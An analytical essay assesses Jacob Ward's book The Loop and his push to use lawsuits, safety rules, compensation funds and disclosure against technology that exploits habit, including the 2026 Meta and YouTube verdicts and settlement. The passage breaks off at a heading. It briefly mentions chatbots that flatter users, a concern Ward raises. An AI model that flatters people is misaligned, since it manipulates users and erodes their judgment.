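# Jacob Ward's proposals in The Loop for regulating and suing over technology that shapes behavior

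## Why Ward wants law instead of willpower

Jacob Ward is an American technology journalist, a former editor-in-chief of *Popular Science* who reported for NBC News from 2018 to 2024. In *The Loop*, published in January 2022, he argues that companies use artificial intelligence to exploit decisions people make without noticing, and that law has to set the limits because willpower cannot. He favors lawsuits, safety rules, compensation funds for injured people, and forcing companies to disclose the data they hold. Ward came to the subject through *Hacking Your Mind*, a PBS series he hosted on the science of decision-making. He interviewed more than 100 psychologists, sociologists and other experts on behavior for the book, according to Pedersen's *Jacob Ward on Artificial Intelligence and a World of Narrowing Choices*.

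### From automatic decisions to fewer choices

Ward's argument starts from the distinction psychologists draw between System 1, which is fast, automatic thinking, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Daniel Kahneman made the terms famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Ward often illustrates System 1 with people who react to a snake in the room without stopping to ask its species, or a parent who sets out for the doctor's office and absentmindedly drives to school. He told Reimer and Bryant, in *The Hidden Dangers of Data*, that System 1 is at least 30 million years old and System 2 only about 70,000. He said people make the vast majority of their decisions with System 1 while believing that they use System 2.

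Automatic decisions follow patterns. Ward writes in his summary of *The Loop* for the Next Big Idea Club that people under pressure and short of information decide in ways that researchers can predict with formulas. Machine learning finds patterns, and a seller can use them without knowing their causes. A program that has compared one listener with a million others can predict the next song that listener will enjoy without any information about why. Software that sorts photographs of dogs from photographs of cats may rely on a green background, since people tend to photograph dogs outdoors.

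Ward also writes that nobody makes money by selling to the slow, cautious mind. One researcher told him that with AI and every US birth certificate he could identify the apartments that need repainting to protect children from lead poisoning, but there is no business in removing lead paint. In 2026, on the podcast The Jordan Harbinger Show, Ward described a man raising funds for chatbots that steer people with addictions toward recovery. The man said that half the time investors suggested he use his knowledge to make products more addictive instead.

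These steps form the loop, Ward's name for a cycle in which AI samples people's unconscious habits, sells them choices based on those habits, and so narrows what they choose next. AI and Faith's *Book Review of The Loop* describes three nested loops: human habit, the industry that records and exploits it, and the decision systems whose recommendations shape the data behind the next recommendations. People also lose skills in the process. Ward usually compares this to using Google Maps, which he says has left him unable to find his way around his own town.

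The evidence for the narrowing is weaker than Ward suggests when he writes on his website that everything the book warned about has now arrived. His navigation comparison has some support. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot, writing in *Scientific Reports* in 2020, linked heavier GPS use to worse spatial memory, though they retested only 13 of their 50 drivers three years later. But a sense of direction is very different from judgment about loans or films. On the Harbinger podcast, Ward cited a newer, prize-winning conference paper, *Artificial Hivemind*. The paper reports that about 70 language models gave similar answers to thousands of open-ended requests. When asked to write a poem about time, for example, many of the models called time a river.

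That finding concerns what the machines offer and doesn't show whether people's tastes shrink to match. A deep-learning engineer who reviewed an advance copy of *The Loop* on NetGalley objected that a recommendation need not change anyone's taste, and that it can lead people with unusual tastes to artists they would otherwise miss. The engineer wanted studies of, for example, how many viewers search for something specific and how many let the next video play. The request is fair, and the loop as a prediction about whole societies still depends on what such studies find.

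### The dinner

Ward told Reimer and Bryant that the book grew out of one evening with a group of young technology founders, who met every month to discuss new papers in behavioral psychology and how to use the findings in their apps. Most of the apps had worthy aims, such as helping people save money or get into shape. That night the founders had invited two addiction experts who ran a consultancy. The pair described an experiment with people who used to take cocaine in nightclubs and had since got sober. Researchers brought them back to a nightclub, showed them lines of white powder on a mirror and told them, truthfully, that it was baking soda. The former users still reported an overwhelming desire to snort it.

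The speakers meant this as part of a sales pitch, not a warning. They said that knowledge of addiction makes behavior easy to shape, and they offered to make the founders' apps as addictive as possible. The guests discussed whether this was ethical. Ward had just been reporting on the opioid epidemic and says he could not keep a journalist's distance. It bothered him that people in the room treated human choice so casually, as though the supply were infinite, and that they had no ethical framework for the work, much less a legal one.

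Ward is the only source for this anecdote, and in the interview he did not name the speakers, identify the experiment, or say what became of the apps. The anecdote explains his alarm better than it supports a claim against any company.

### Self-help and its limits

According to AI and Faith's reviewer, Ward reports in the book that knowing about a bias neither prevents it nor reduces its effect, and that research on habits supports avoiding temptation rather than resisting it. Ward, a recovering alcoholic, applies this to himself by staying out of bars, where the dark wood, the smell and the dim lights set off the old habit. A phone is harder to avoid because many people need one for work.

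The companies also have the better experts. Ward says many of the behavioral scientists he interviewed were at a university one year and at a large company the next. AI also works on millions of people at a time, so one person's escape changes very little. He told Pedersen in 2022 that people, especially those in technology, put too much emphasis on what the individual can do to push back. He said lawyers first needed to file a batch of lawsuits and subpoena the companies, so that the public could see what the companies know about their users.

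Ward's remedy is to sue, because he thinks it is "just unrealistic" to expect people to stand up alone to the most powerful organizations in the history of capitalism, which employ the best behavioral scientists. In 2026, Jordan Harbinger put to him the common objection that adults are responsible for their own choices. Ward agreed that some personal responsibility would be necessary, and he hopes people will come to look after their brains as they look after their bodies. But he hears talk of personal responsibility, along with calls for media literacy, mostly from executives.

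Around the start of 2026, Joel Beasley, the host of Modern CTO, offered a friendlier version of the objection in the episode *How AI Will Dissolve Our Brains Just Like Google Maps*. He suggested that someone who sees the danger can build the discipline to stay sharp. Ward agreed that some people will, and that they will be the winners, but he doubted that society should build only for them. He compared the problem to cigarettes, which millions of smokers could not resist through stoicism and which the country reined in as a matter of public health.

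With this reply, Ward only has to show that a product overcomes the willpower of enough people, predictably enough, to give the public an interest in how it works. He doesn't have to show that any particular user was helpless. This argument suits a regulator better than a single plaintiff, because a defense lawyer will go through the plaintiff's own decisions one at a time.

### Keeping some inefficiency on purpose

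Ward's legal program rests on a design principle, that a society should "encode some inefficiencies", by which he means protecting human values that a faster system would strip out. His best example came from a federal judge, who told him that AI could make entering a plea of guilty or not guilty far easier, perhaps as easy as swiping left or right on a phone. Courts should not want that. A defendant has to appear in person and go through a series of formalities, and in Ward's telling the trouble is deliberate, because it makes the defendant stop and think. A deliberate delay or extra step that gives people time to think before they act is generally called friction.

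Real courtrooms don't fit the example well. In *Zoom Pleas*, Mohr recalls handling first appearances as a California judge in the spring of 2024. Judges had to come to the courthouse even for a brief matter like a plea, but everyone else could appear by video, and almost everyone did. Physical presence does not guarantee reflection either. In *Rushed Justice*, Smith, Stice and Izes observed two misdemeanor courts and found defendants giving up their right to a lawyer and pleading guilty as a kind of ritual. The judge dominated the hearing, police stood by, the legal language was dense, and each defendant had watched others plead guilty first. The defendants deliberated little despite all this formality. Anyone who writes friction into law would therefore have to specify what the pause is for and check that people use it that way.

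Ward practices friction himself. He owns a Brick, a small device that works with software on the phone. The user chooses which apps to block and taps the phone against the device, and the apps stay locked until the user walks back and taps it again. Ward, who calls himself a TikTok addict, keeps one in his office and another upstairs. He also suggests a locker for the phone at home, or going for a walk without it. (The Brick is a small exception to his rule about money, since a company evidently does earn some by selling to the slow mind.)

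David Grüning and colleagues (2023) studied a similar tool, an app called one sec, which inserts a short pause before a chosen app opens. Users gave up on 36% of their attempts to open the chosen app, and they tried about 37% less often in the sixth week than in the first. But these people were willing to use such a tool, and Ward sees the reliance on willing users as the limit of all such measures. He told The Jordan Harbinger Show that it is "unfair" to think the job is entirely up to the individual, just as it was unfair to expect an earlier generation to know that it should stop smoking.

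Reviewers disagreed about how much of a remedy the book contains. In an extract on Book Marks' *The Loop* page, the San Francisco Chronicle's critic takes the value of difficulty to be Ward's answer to how to fight back, and seems to like it. Cathy O'Neil, reviewing the book for the New York Times, called its survey of human biases fascinating. She also thought that Ward had a hard task, because most people assume such systems will target somebody else, and that not all of his examples work. Hachette Book Group's *The Loop* page quotes only her praise. Gabriel Nicholas, whom Book Marks lists as the Washington Post's reviewer, was harsher. He thought that many of the examples do not fit the picture of AI as a force for evil and that the book has little new to offer.

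The engineer on NetGalley found lofty ideals and a good deal of pessimism in the book, but no concrete action items. AI and Faith's reviewer came away from the final chapters more hopeful, and lists their contents: apps that coach parents or advise homeowners in fire zones, court victories over makers of casino-style games, and a federal program for vaccine injuries as a model for compensating people whom AI harms. These are precedents and examples, so a reader looking for a list of steps could still feel the book lacks one.

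### Whether the case needs two systems

Ward treats the two-system picture as the settled result of 50 years of research, but psychologists are more divided. Kahneman himself called the systems fictitious characters, a convenient way of talking rather than two parts of a brain. David Melnikoff and John Bargh went further in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018). They noted that, on the usual account, a fast process should also be unconscious, unintended and hard to control, while a slow one should be conscious, intended and easy to control. In practice, a process can have some of these properties without the others. The parent in Ward's example set out for school on purpose and could have stopped at any moment, yet was steering with almost no attention.

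Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich (2013) defend a narrower version of the distinction. They define deliberate thought as thought that draws on working memory, the small store of information a person can hold in mind at once, and say that traits such as slowness only tend to accompany it. The idea of an ancient brain beneath a modern one has held up less well. Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen (2020) argued that it is bad biology to claim that evolution laid new, rational structures on top of old, animal ones.

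Ward's number has even weaker support. He told Pedersen that people are "probably" making more than 90% of their choices with the instinctive system, but cited no study. Any such figure depends on what counts as a choice, for example whether every turn of the steering wheel counts or only the decision to drive. The nearest measurement is of habit, which is only one part of automatic thinking. Wendy Wood, Jeffrey Quinn and Deborah Kashy (2002) asked people to record every hour what they were doing, and classed roughly a third to a half of it as habit, meaning things they did almost daily in the same setting. The diaries don't refute Ward's figure, but they don't support it either.

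To rule for a plaintiff, a court needs evidence that a particular design changed what people did, that harm followed, and that the company knew or should have known. A plaintiff can have strong evidence of this even while psychologists dispute why the design works. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied a US company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan unless they opted out, and participation rose from about half to more than four fifths. The design caused the increase, whether it worked through procrastination, inertia or trust in the employer. Ward similarly credits the 2026 jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube to internal documents in which the companies discussed how they design for children, which jurors could read without accepting a theory of the mind.

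The two-system picture matters more to Ward's larger claim, that nearly everyone is defenseless against nearly all of this technology. Without it, he needs separate claims about features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, virtual coins and flattering chatbots, and some of those claims will turn out to be weak. Each needs its own proof, and the companies hold the best data, which is a good reason to put the subpoenas first, as Ward does.

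## Lawsuits as a way to expose and price harm

Ward expects lawsuits to compensate plaintiffs, but also to show jurors what a company knows about its users, put a price on the product's design through damages, and lead other plaintiffs to sue. The evidence comes out through subpoenas and discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and data. After a Los Angeles jury ruled against Meta and YouTube in March 2026, Ward wrote in his newsletter, The Rip Current, that discovery had produced material "a reporter works her whole life to access". In a Rip Current podcast episode the same week, *The Era of Unaccountable Design Is Over* (2026), he added that American law could now put a price on the way companies arrange people's choices.

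Discovery works best on companies that keep written records. On The Jordan Harbinger Show, Ward gave an example where it fails. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, runs a clinic for people who have wrongly lost food or housing benefits. Ward says state agencies increasingly tell the judge that software made the decision and they don't know how. The software's makers, when subpoenaed, don't know either. He thinks the law will have to hold companies liable for discriminatory results whether or not anyone can explain them, or increase the liability of anyone who uses a system that nobody can inspect. Social media companies are easier targets for discovery because they measure how a feature affects the time teenagers spend on their platforms, and their staff discuss the results in writing.

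### From regulation to the courts

When the book came out, Ward wanted both lawsuits and regulation. He answered "Absolutely" when Pedersen suggested that some form of government regulation was essential. He was encouraged that critics of the industry were joining the government, and he described lawsuits as one important part of the push. In 2026, he recalled that he had also expected somebody to win the presidency by promising to regulate these companies.

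By 2026 he was telling Harbinger that the job was "down to the courts", and to the ambulance chasers. The technology executives had felt singled out by the Biden administration and turned toward Donald Trump. Congress had never regulated social media, Ward said, and the country had no federal law even on data privacy. (That goes a little too far, since a 1998 federal law protects the data of children under 13, and the states used it against Meta.)

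The shift makes each case matter more, because plaintiffs have to win if the courts are the only check. A lawsuit meant to inform a legislature can do some good even if the plaintiff loses, since the documents still become public.

### The social casino cases

Ward's early evidence that suing works comes from social casino games, apps that imitate casino games such as slot machines and sell players virtual coins they cannot cash out. He told Pedersen about a former Facebook consultant he had met at a party, who had helped sell these games. The sellers drew areas on a map and ran predictive software on Facebook's data to find the people there who were most likely to spend money on an addictive game.

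Once the companies had found such players, they worked to keep them, often by giving heavy spenders a personal "VIP" host who sent them free coins. Cyrus Farivar, reporting for NBC News in 2020, interviewed 21 people who said they had become hooked on casino-style games. One, a nurse in Houston, estimated that she and her husband had spent $150,000 on a single game in two years.

The players' lawyers relied on a Washington state law that lets people recover money they lose at illegal gambling. The state's definition of gambling covers bets of anything of value, including credit that buys more play. Cheryl Kater, who had lost more than $1,000 in the Big Fish Casino app, sued its owner. In *Kater v. Churchill Downs* (2018), a federal appeals court ruled that virtual chips were things of value because players needed them to go on playing. Settlements worth more than $650 million followed. The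 two largest were $415 million over DoubleDown Casino, which came after Ward's book, and $155 million over Big Fish. High 5 Games went to trial instead, and in February 2025 a federal jury awarded players nearly $25 million.

These plaintiffs had to show that they lost money and that the game met Washington's definition of gambling, not that a company had manipulated them. In 2017 another federal appeals court, applying a Maryland law less favorable to players, rejected a suit over a casino inside the game *Game of War*. Ward can fairly cite the Washington cases as proof that courts will take money back from companies that profit from compulsive spending. But those cases succeeded because a legislature had already written the rule, which supports his 2022 position better than his 2026 one.

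### What lawsuits did to tobacco

Ward's favorite precedent is the litigation against tobacco companies. He says that people "had to sue" to change the culture of smoking, that lawsuits brought the tobacco companies under some control, and that the same is about to happen to the technology industry. The history of tobacco litigation supports a more modest claim than his.

From the 1950s to the early 1990s, smokers sued repeatedly and collected almost nothing. The companies outspent them and told jurors that smokers had chosen to smoke. In 1994, internal papers copied by a paralegal reached the press, and a lawsuit by Minnesota forced the companies to produce some 35 million pages. The documents showed that executives had privately called nicotine addictive decades earlier. States also sued to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers, which weakened the companies' best defense, that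 the plaintiff had chosen to smoke.

In the main settlement, reached in November 1998, the largest cigarette manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop advertising with billboards and cartoon characters. They immediately raised prices to cover the cost, which discouraged smoking, especially among the young. The states spent most of the money on things other than discouraging smoking.

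Legislatures and city councils, not the settlement, banned smoking in bars, which Ward mentions alongside the lawsuits. They did so largely to protect workers from other people's smoke, and California's ban reached bars ten months before the settlement. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco only in 2009. The share of American adults who smoked had already fallen from about 42% in 1965 to about 24% by 1998, after official health warnings, taxes and limits on advertising. It has since fallen to about 11%. Lawsuits exposed the industry and raised cigarette prices, but they came late and were one of several influences on smoking.

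Apps also differ from cigarettes in ways that mostly help the companies. Cigarettes are all much alike, and researchers can count the lung cancers. With apps, each person sees a different feed, many people get something useful from it, and the harm is harder to measure. Apps also carry speech, which gives their makers constitutional and statutory defenses that tobacco companies never had for the cigarette itself. But apps are a better target in one respect, because Meta can change Instagram for every teenager in the country overnight, whereas nobody ever managed to make a safe cigarette.

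### The verdicts of March 2026

The Los Angeles case was a bellwether, an early trial chosen from many similar lawsuits to show how the rest may go. The plaintiff, a young woman known in court as K.G.M., said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. Her lawyers said endless feeds, autoplay and notifications were meant to hook children, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

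On March 25 the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent and blamed them for her depression and anxiety. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million, and YouTube's was $1.8 million.

A day earlier, a jury in Santa Fe had ruled against Meta in a suit by the state of New Mexico. After a trial of nearly seven weeks, the jurors decided that Meta was damaging the mental health of children and knew it, and that the company had hidden its knowledge of the sexual exploitation of children on its apps (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They found thousands of violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act, and the penalty came to $375 million.

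Both sets of lawyers had to get around Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields internet companies from most liability for what their users post. K.G.M.'s lawyers relied on design liability, which is legal responsibility for harm caused by how a product is built. New Mexico attacked Meta's design choices and misleading statements. Ward told Yang and Hudgins of PBS NewsHour that the two cases "step around" the law and leave the companies in a very new situation.

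This route is older than that, and narrower than Ward suggests. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed crash. In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits, ruled on the features one by one. She allowed product claims over weak parental controls and age checks, but held that Section 230 barred such claims over endless feeds and the lack of default time limits or late-night blocks. The state judge in Los Angeles read Section 230 more narrowly and let a broader negligence claim go to the jury.

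### Appeals and settlements

The Los Angeles judge refused in June to overturn the verdict against Meta and Google (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026; *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

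A judge alone heard the second phase of New Mexico's case. On August 6 he ruled that Meta's platforms had created a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that damages the health or safety of a whole community. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the harm (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). He also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. According to PBS, Meta has no deadline for these measures and plans to appeal. The judge refused to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms, according to PPC Land. Those algorithms are the part of the product closest to what Ward calls the loop.

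The largest result was a settlement. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland on August 18, and eight days later Meta settled with 47 states and several other jurisdictions. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) put the total at between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion. About $5 billion of that depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms, so the states have a reason to pursue those companies next. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

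*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, explains that users under 18 will have a daily limit of two hours and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and that only a parent can lift either one. If Meta's rivals accept similar terms, the limit drops to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. This is the kind of friction Ward wants, and it applies to children who did not ask for it. It also covers areas where the judge had found that Section 230 barred product claims.

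But the settlement priced the harm at the expense of exposing it. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the trial ended before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could testify. An independent auditor will see Meta's internal data. But in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, says the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The tobacco companies, by contrast, had to put their internal documents online. Other critics in the article say the settlement leaves infinite scroll alone and relies too heavily on parents.

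The second Los Angeles bellwether was only the second youth social media addiction case with individual plaintiffs to go to trial, according to Reuters' *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction* (2026). Meta settled during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*, and Snap settled the next Monday, according to *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. So in early November 2026, K.G.M.'s was still the only verdict in such a case, and it was under appeal.

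### Ward's arithmetic

On the evening of the Los Angeles verdict, Ward told Yang and Hudgins that it had set a kind of price per plaintiff. About 350 families had similar cases waiting, and awards of $6 million each would total $2.1 billion. That figure extrapolates from a single verdict. It assumes that every family wins and that every jury awards what K.G.M. received, half of which was punitive damages.

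His larger figure comes from New Mexico, where he said the jury had reduced the penalty from a maximum of $5,000 per teenager to $1,800. Ward said the same rate across the pending cases would cost the companies $40 billion. Dividing $40 billion by $1,800 gives about 22 million, roughly the number of Americans aged 13 to 17. The estimate would therefore require successful lawsuits covering nearly every teenager in the country, although Ward described it as the total for cases already filed.

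Ward's $1,800 figure doesn't match the verdict either. TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* reports that the penalty reflects the maximum of $5,000 per violation. At that rate, $375 million covers 75,000 violations. At $1,800 each, it would cover about 208,000 teenagers, so Ward may have divided the total by the number of teenagers using Meta's apps in the state. That is a legitimate average, but the jury didn't set it as a price. Other states' statutes have their own maximums and ways of counting violations. Families and school districts generally have to prove their own losses and cannot claim the state's penalty.

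The August settlement is a better check on Ward's guess. Even the maximum of $17.1 billion, which Meta will pay over ten years, comes to less than $800 for each of the same 22 million teenagers. The true average is somewhat higher because Texas, Florida and New Mexico did not join. Ward guessed too high, but he was right that the $6 million would be a tiny part of the total.

A settlement may not be large enough to change a company's behavior by itself. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reports that Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion. The settlement will cost Meta at most about $1.7 billion a year, or less than 1% of that revenue. The required changes to its apps probably matter more than the money.

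### Behavioral harm as a third kind of injury

Ward told Harbinger that the United States has punished only physical and financial injury for almost its entire history. He thinks the verdicts add a third kind, behavioral harm, his term for damage to a person's ability to make healthy choices.

The Los Angeles jury compensated K.G.M. for depression and anxiety, which are illnesses, rather than for behavioral harm itself. Her compulsive use was the link between the design and the illness, and The Rip Current's *The Verdict That Could End Social Media as We Know It* (2026) calls it a "substantial factor" in her mental health crisis. To establish behavioral harm as an injury of its own, a court would have to compensate someone who had lost time or self-control without becoming ill.

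There is also legal precedent for suing over psychological injury. In *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), the California Supreme Court let a mother sue over the shock of watching a car kill her daughter. In 1980 the same court dropped the requirement that such distress cause a physical injury.

A jury's verdict does not bind other courts, so the verdicts so far have not set the legal precedent Ward speaks of. They have mainly changed what lawyers on both sides expect the next case to cost. The appeals could produce a ruling that binds lower courts, either for or against Ward's position.

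New Mexico's nuisance ruling comes closer to Ward's idea because it treats the damage as harm to a whole population. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared it to holding a polluting factory responsible for a toxic emission. But even there, the court named a mental health crisis and sexual exploitation as the harms. In the Los Angeles case, the jurors did something new by accepting habit-forming design as a legal cause of illness, even though the plaintiff had picked up the phone herself. That is an important change, but a smaller one than recognizing a new category of injury.

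### Objections to suing

A plaintiff suing for negligence has to prove carelessness and a resulting injury, not addiction itself, so a court can leave the meaning of addiction undecided, as it can the dispute over System 1 and System 2. This partly answers critics of these suits, who say that addiction is too vague a basis for liability. American psychiatry's diagnostic manual recognizes gambling disorder but not social media addiction, and many harmless products are hard to put down.

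It is harder to prove that the product caused the injury. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that the use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. K.G.M. also had trouble at home and a history of mental health problems, which Meta stressed at trial. Ward answers that the companies made a vulnerable child worse, and the law supports this argument because a harmful product need not be the only cause. A few people can also be severely affected even when the average effect is small. But each plaintiff then has to show that she is one of them, which makes it hard to repeat one verdict in thousands of cases.

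Suits are slow as well. New Mexico filed its complaint in December 2023, and New Mexico's First Judicial District Court (2026) entered its final judgment 32 months later, with an appeal still to come. Lawyers who work for a share of the damages also prefer severe injuries, so people with milder ones may never find a lawyer. KANW (2026) reports that even after his victory, the state's attorney general complained that decades-old laws still limit his power to protect children online. Ward would reply that Congress has offered nothing faster, which is a good reason to sue. But the Meta settlement suggests that lawsuits work better when legislators are also considering a law. James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, credited the deal both to the evidence emerging at the trial and to pending legislation in California.

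The companies' strongest legal argument may be that design is protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. The Court left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to what users do, which fairly describes the systems that worry Ward. A night-time block or a limit on notifications is easier to defend because it applies regardless of what the posts say. Meta agreed to its new limits, so the settlement did not test them against the First Amendment. A company that refuses similar terms can still argue that they restrict its speech.

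## Safety rules, compensation funds and disclosure as models

A lawsuit starts after someone has been hurt. Ward also admires laws that made cars safer, paid people injured by vaccines without a trial, or forced casinos to share what they knew about their customers.

### Backup cameras

Ward told Reimer and Bryant that 30 to 60 American children a year used to die in their family's driveway because a parent backing out could not see them. Opioids, guns and car crashes kill far more people, but Congress decided that even these deaths were too many and required backup cameras. Ward concludes that a society needs "a language beyond spreadsheets" for values that cost money to protect.

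His figures vary. TWiT's *The Illusion of Neutrality*, a summary of a later podcast interview, gives his estimate as 60 to 100 deaths a year. The official figures come from *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of car safety. Cars and light trucks moving in reverse account for 210 deaths and 15,000 injuries a year. Children under 5 make up 31% of the deaths, or about 65, and people aged 70 or older another 26%. Ward's estimate is roughly right for small children but leaves out most of the victims.

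In October 2002, a doctor named Greg Gulbransen backed his SUV over his two-year-old son, Cameron. For years, carmakers opposed the bill named after the boy, but their trade group supported the final version, according to Edmunds' *Preventing Backover Deaths*. U.S. Congress' *Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act of 2007* (2008) became law that February and gave the regulator three years to write a rule that would help drivers detect what was behind them. Carmakers could use mirrors, sensors, cameras or other technology.

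Congress required a result, and NHTSA found that only cameras would achieve it. In the agency's tests, most drivers ignored a sensor's warning or paused only briefly before continuing to reverse. Mirrors showed an image that was too small and distorted.

The deadline passed in February 2011, and the government postponed the rule several times, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Finalizes Rule Requiring New Vehicles to Possess Rear Visibility Technology*. Ward's favorite example of a legislature doing its job needed a lawsuit to complete it. The rule came out in 2014, after advocacy groups had sued the Department of Transportation, according to PowerNation's *All New U.S. Cars Now Required To Have Backup Cameras* (2018). Every new car had to comply by May 1, 2018, more than 15 years after Cameron's death.

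### The cost of each life saved

NHTSA expected 73% of new vehicles to have cameras by 2018 anyway. It estimated that equipping the other 27% would cost between $546 million and $620 million a year and prevent 13 to 15 deaths, which works out to $36 million to $48 million per death prevented. Cameras also prevent injuries and dented bumpers, so NHTSA subtracted the savings on repairs and counted each injury as a fraction of a death. This lowered the cost to between $15.9 million and $26.3 million per "equivalent life saved".

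At the time, the Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at about $9 million. By the government's estimate, the benefits were only about half to two thirds of the costs. The costs still exceeded the benefits when NHTSA assumed that the law had prompted some of the cameras already on sale.

The regulator then gave reasons it could not put into the table. The victims are often too young to understand the danger, and the driver is often a parent, so the family bears an "exceptionally high emotional cost". GAO's *Department of Transportation* (2014), a review by Congress's auditors, repeats these reasons, and its only objection is that the rule was to take effect less than 60 days after Congress received it.

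This supports Ward's point. A government can lawfully protect a value even when its cost-benefit figures do not justify protecting it, and here it did so openly. But Congress had already made the moral choice, and NHTSA still used its figures to choose the cheapest rule that would carry it out.

The parenting blog Free-Range Kids asked whether it makes sense to require an expensive measure that saves few lives. At $9 million a life, the same money could save two or three times as many people elsewhere, including some children. Ward acknowledges that protecting such values costs money, but he doesn't discuss what else the money could buy.

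Backup cameras seem to help. Kids and Car Safety's *Mandate for Backup Cameras in New Vehicles is Associated with Near-50% Reduction* (2025) reports 78% fewer deaths among small children after the mandate, along with the fall in severe injuries. But the researchers had only 71 cases from one trauma center and 28 from the advocacy group's own list. NHTSA had expected cameras to prevent about 30% of these accidents, so chance or some other change probably explains part of the drop.

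The rule also covers only vehicles moving backward. Streetsblog's *Senator Calls on Feds to Mandate Frontover Cameras on Huge Cars* (2022) reports that drivers moving slowly forward killed an estimated 366 people in 2015, and no similar rule addresses those deaths. A rule against one feature of an app could likewise leave harm from other features unaddressed.

### Counting lost agency

Deaths in driveways are easy to count, but federal crash statistics concentrated on public roads. The 2008 act therefore also ordered a public database of deaths and injuries that happen elsewhere. Ward could reasonably ask for a similar database for apps.

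Nobody has agreed on what to record. If two people each watch videos for three hours, the app's log may look the same even though one has lost control of the evening and the other is enjoying a night off. NHTSA could also test its remedy, the backup camera, by putting an unexpected object behind a car and watching whether the driver stopped. The camera takes nothing away from the driver, whereas a limit on a feed removes something many users want.

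Ward told Modern CTO that he would like chatbots to flatter people less and to stop talking about themselves in the first person, since neither habit is necessary for the work. Researchers could test both changes. But Ward recalled that people complained when a new version of ChatGPT became more neutral. A regulator could measure whether less flattery reduces use, but would still have to decide how much use is too much. The Meta settlement avoids that question by setting limits for children at particular hours, and most workable rules will probably have to be similarly narrow.

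### Seat belts

Seat belts are a harder case than cameras because they work only if people put them on. Wearing one in the front seat reduces deaths by about 45%, according to McKinsey's *Nauto's Stefan Heck says AI will surpass the seatbelt in vehicle safety*. The federal government required belts in new cars from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore them.

In between, the regulator tried making it inconvenient to drive without a seat belt. Many 1974 models would not start until the people in front had buckled up, and drivers hated this so much that Congress banned the requirement in October 1974. States then made it an offense not to wear a belt, beginning with New York in 1984, and use has since risen above 90%. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that these laws saved lives, though fewer than the regulator had estimated.

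This history counts slightly against Ward's argument, because the public rejected friction built into the product, and the laws that worked put a duty on the individual, which is the approach he wants to get away from.

### The vaccine injury program

According to AI and Faith's reviewer, *The Loop* suggests the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program as a model for handling harm from socially necessary technology, including AI. This no-fault program pays injured people from a fund without requiring proof that the maker did anything wrong.

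Congress created the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986 because lawsuits were driving companies out of the vaccine business. Most parents who sued over the vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus lost, but a few won enormous verdicts, and by the middle of the decade only one company still made the vaccine. Later studies found no link between the vaccine and many of the brain injuries in those suits, which shows that juries can be wrong about causes. American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* lists compensating people, preserving the supply of vaccines and stabilizing their cost among the program's aims.

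The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so the tax on a measles, mumps and rubella shot is $2.25. An injured person files a claim against the federal health department, not the manufacturer. A special master, an official who acts as a judge, decides the claim in the "vaccine court." In a review of Anna Kirkland's book on the court, Heimer (2018) notes that the special masters face much uncertainty about which injuries deserve payment.

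An official table reduces some of that uncertainty by listing injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If a severe allergic reaction begins within four hours of a tetanus shot, for example, the law presumes that the shot caused it. People whose injuries don't fit the table have to prove the cause themselves. The fund covers medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and usually pays the claimant's lawyer even if the claim fails. It has paid out more than $5 billion.

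### Why a fund conflicts with lawsuits

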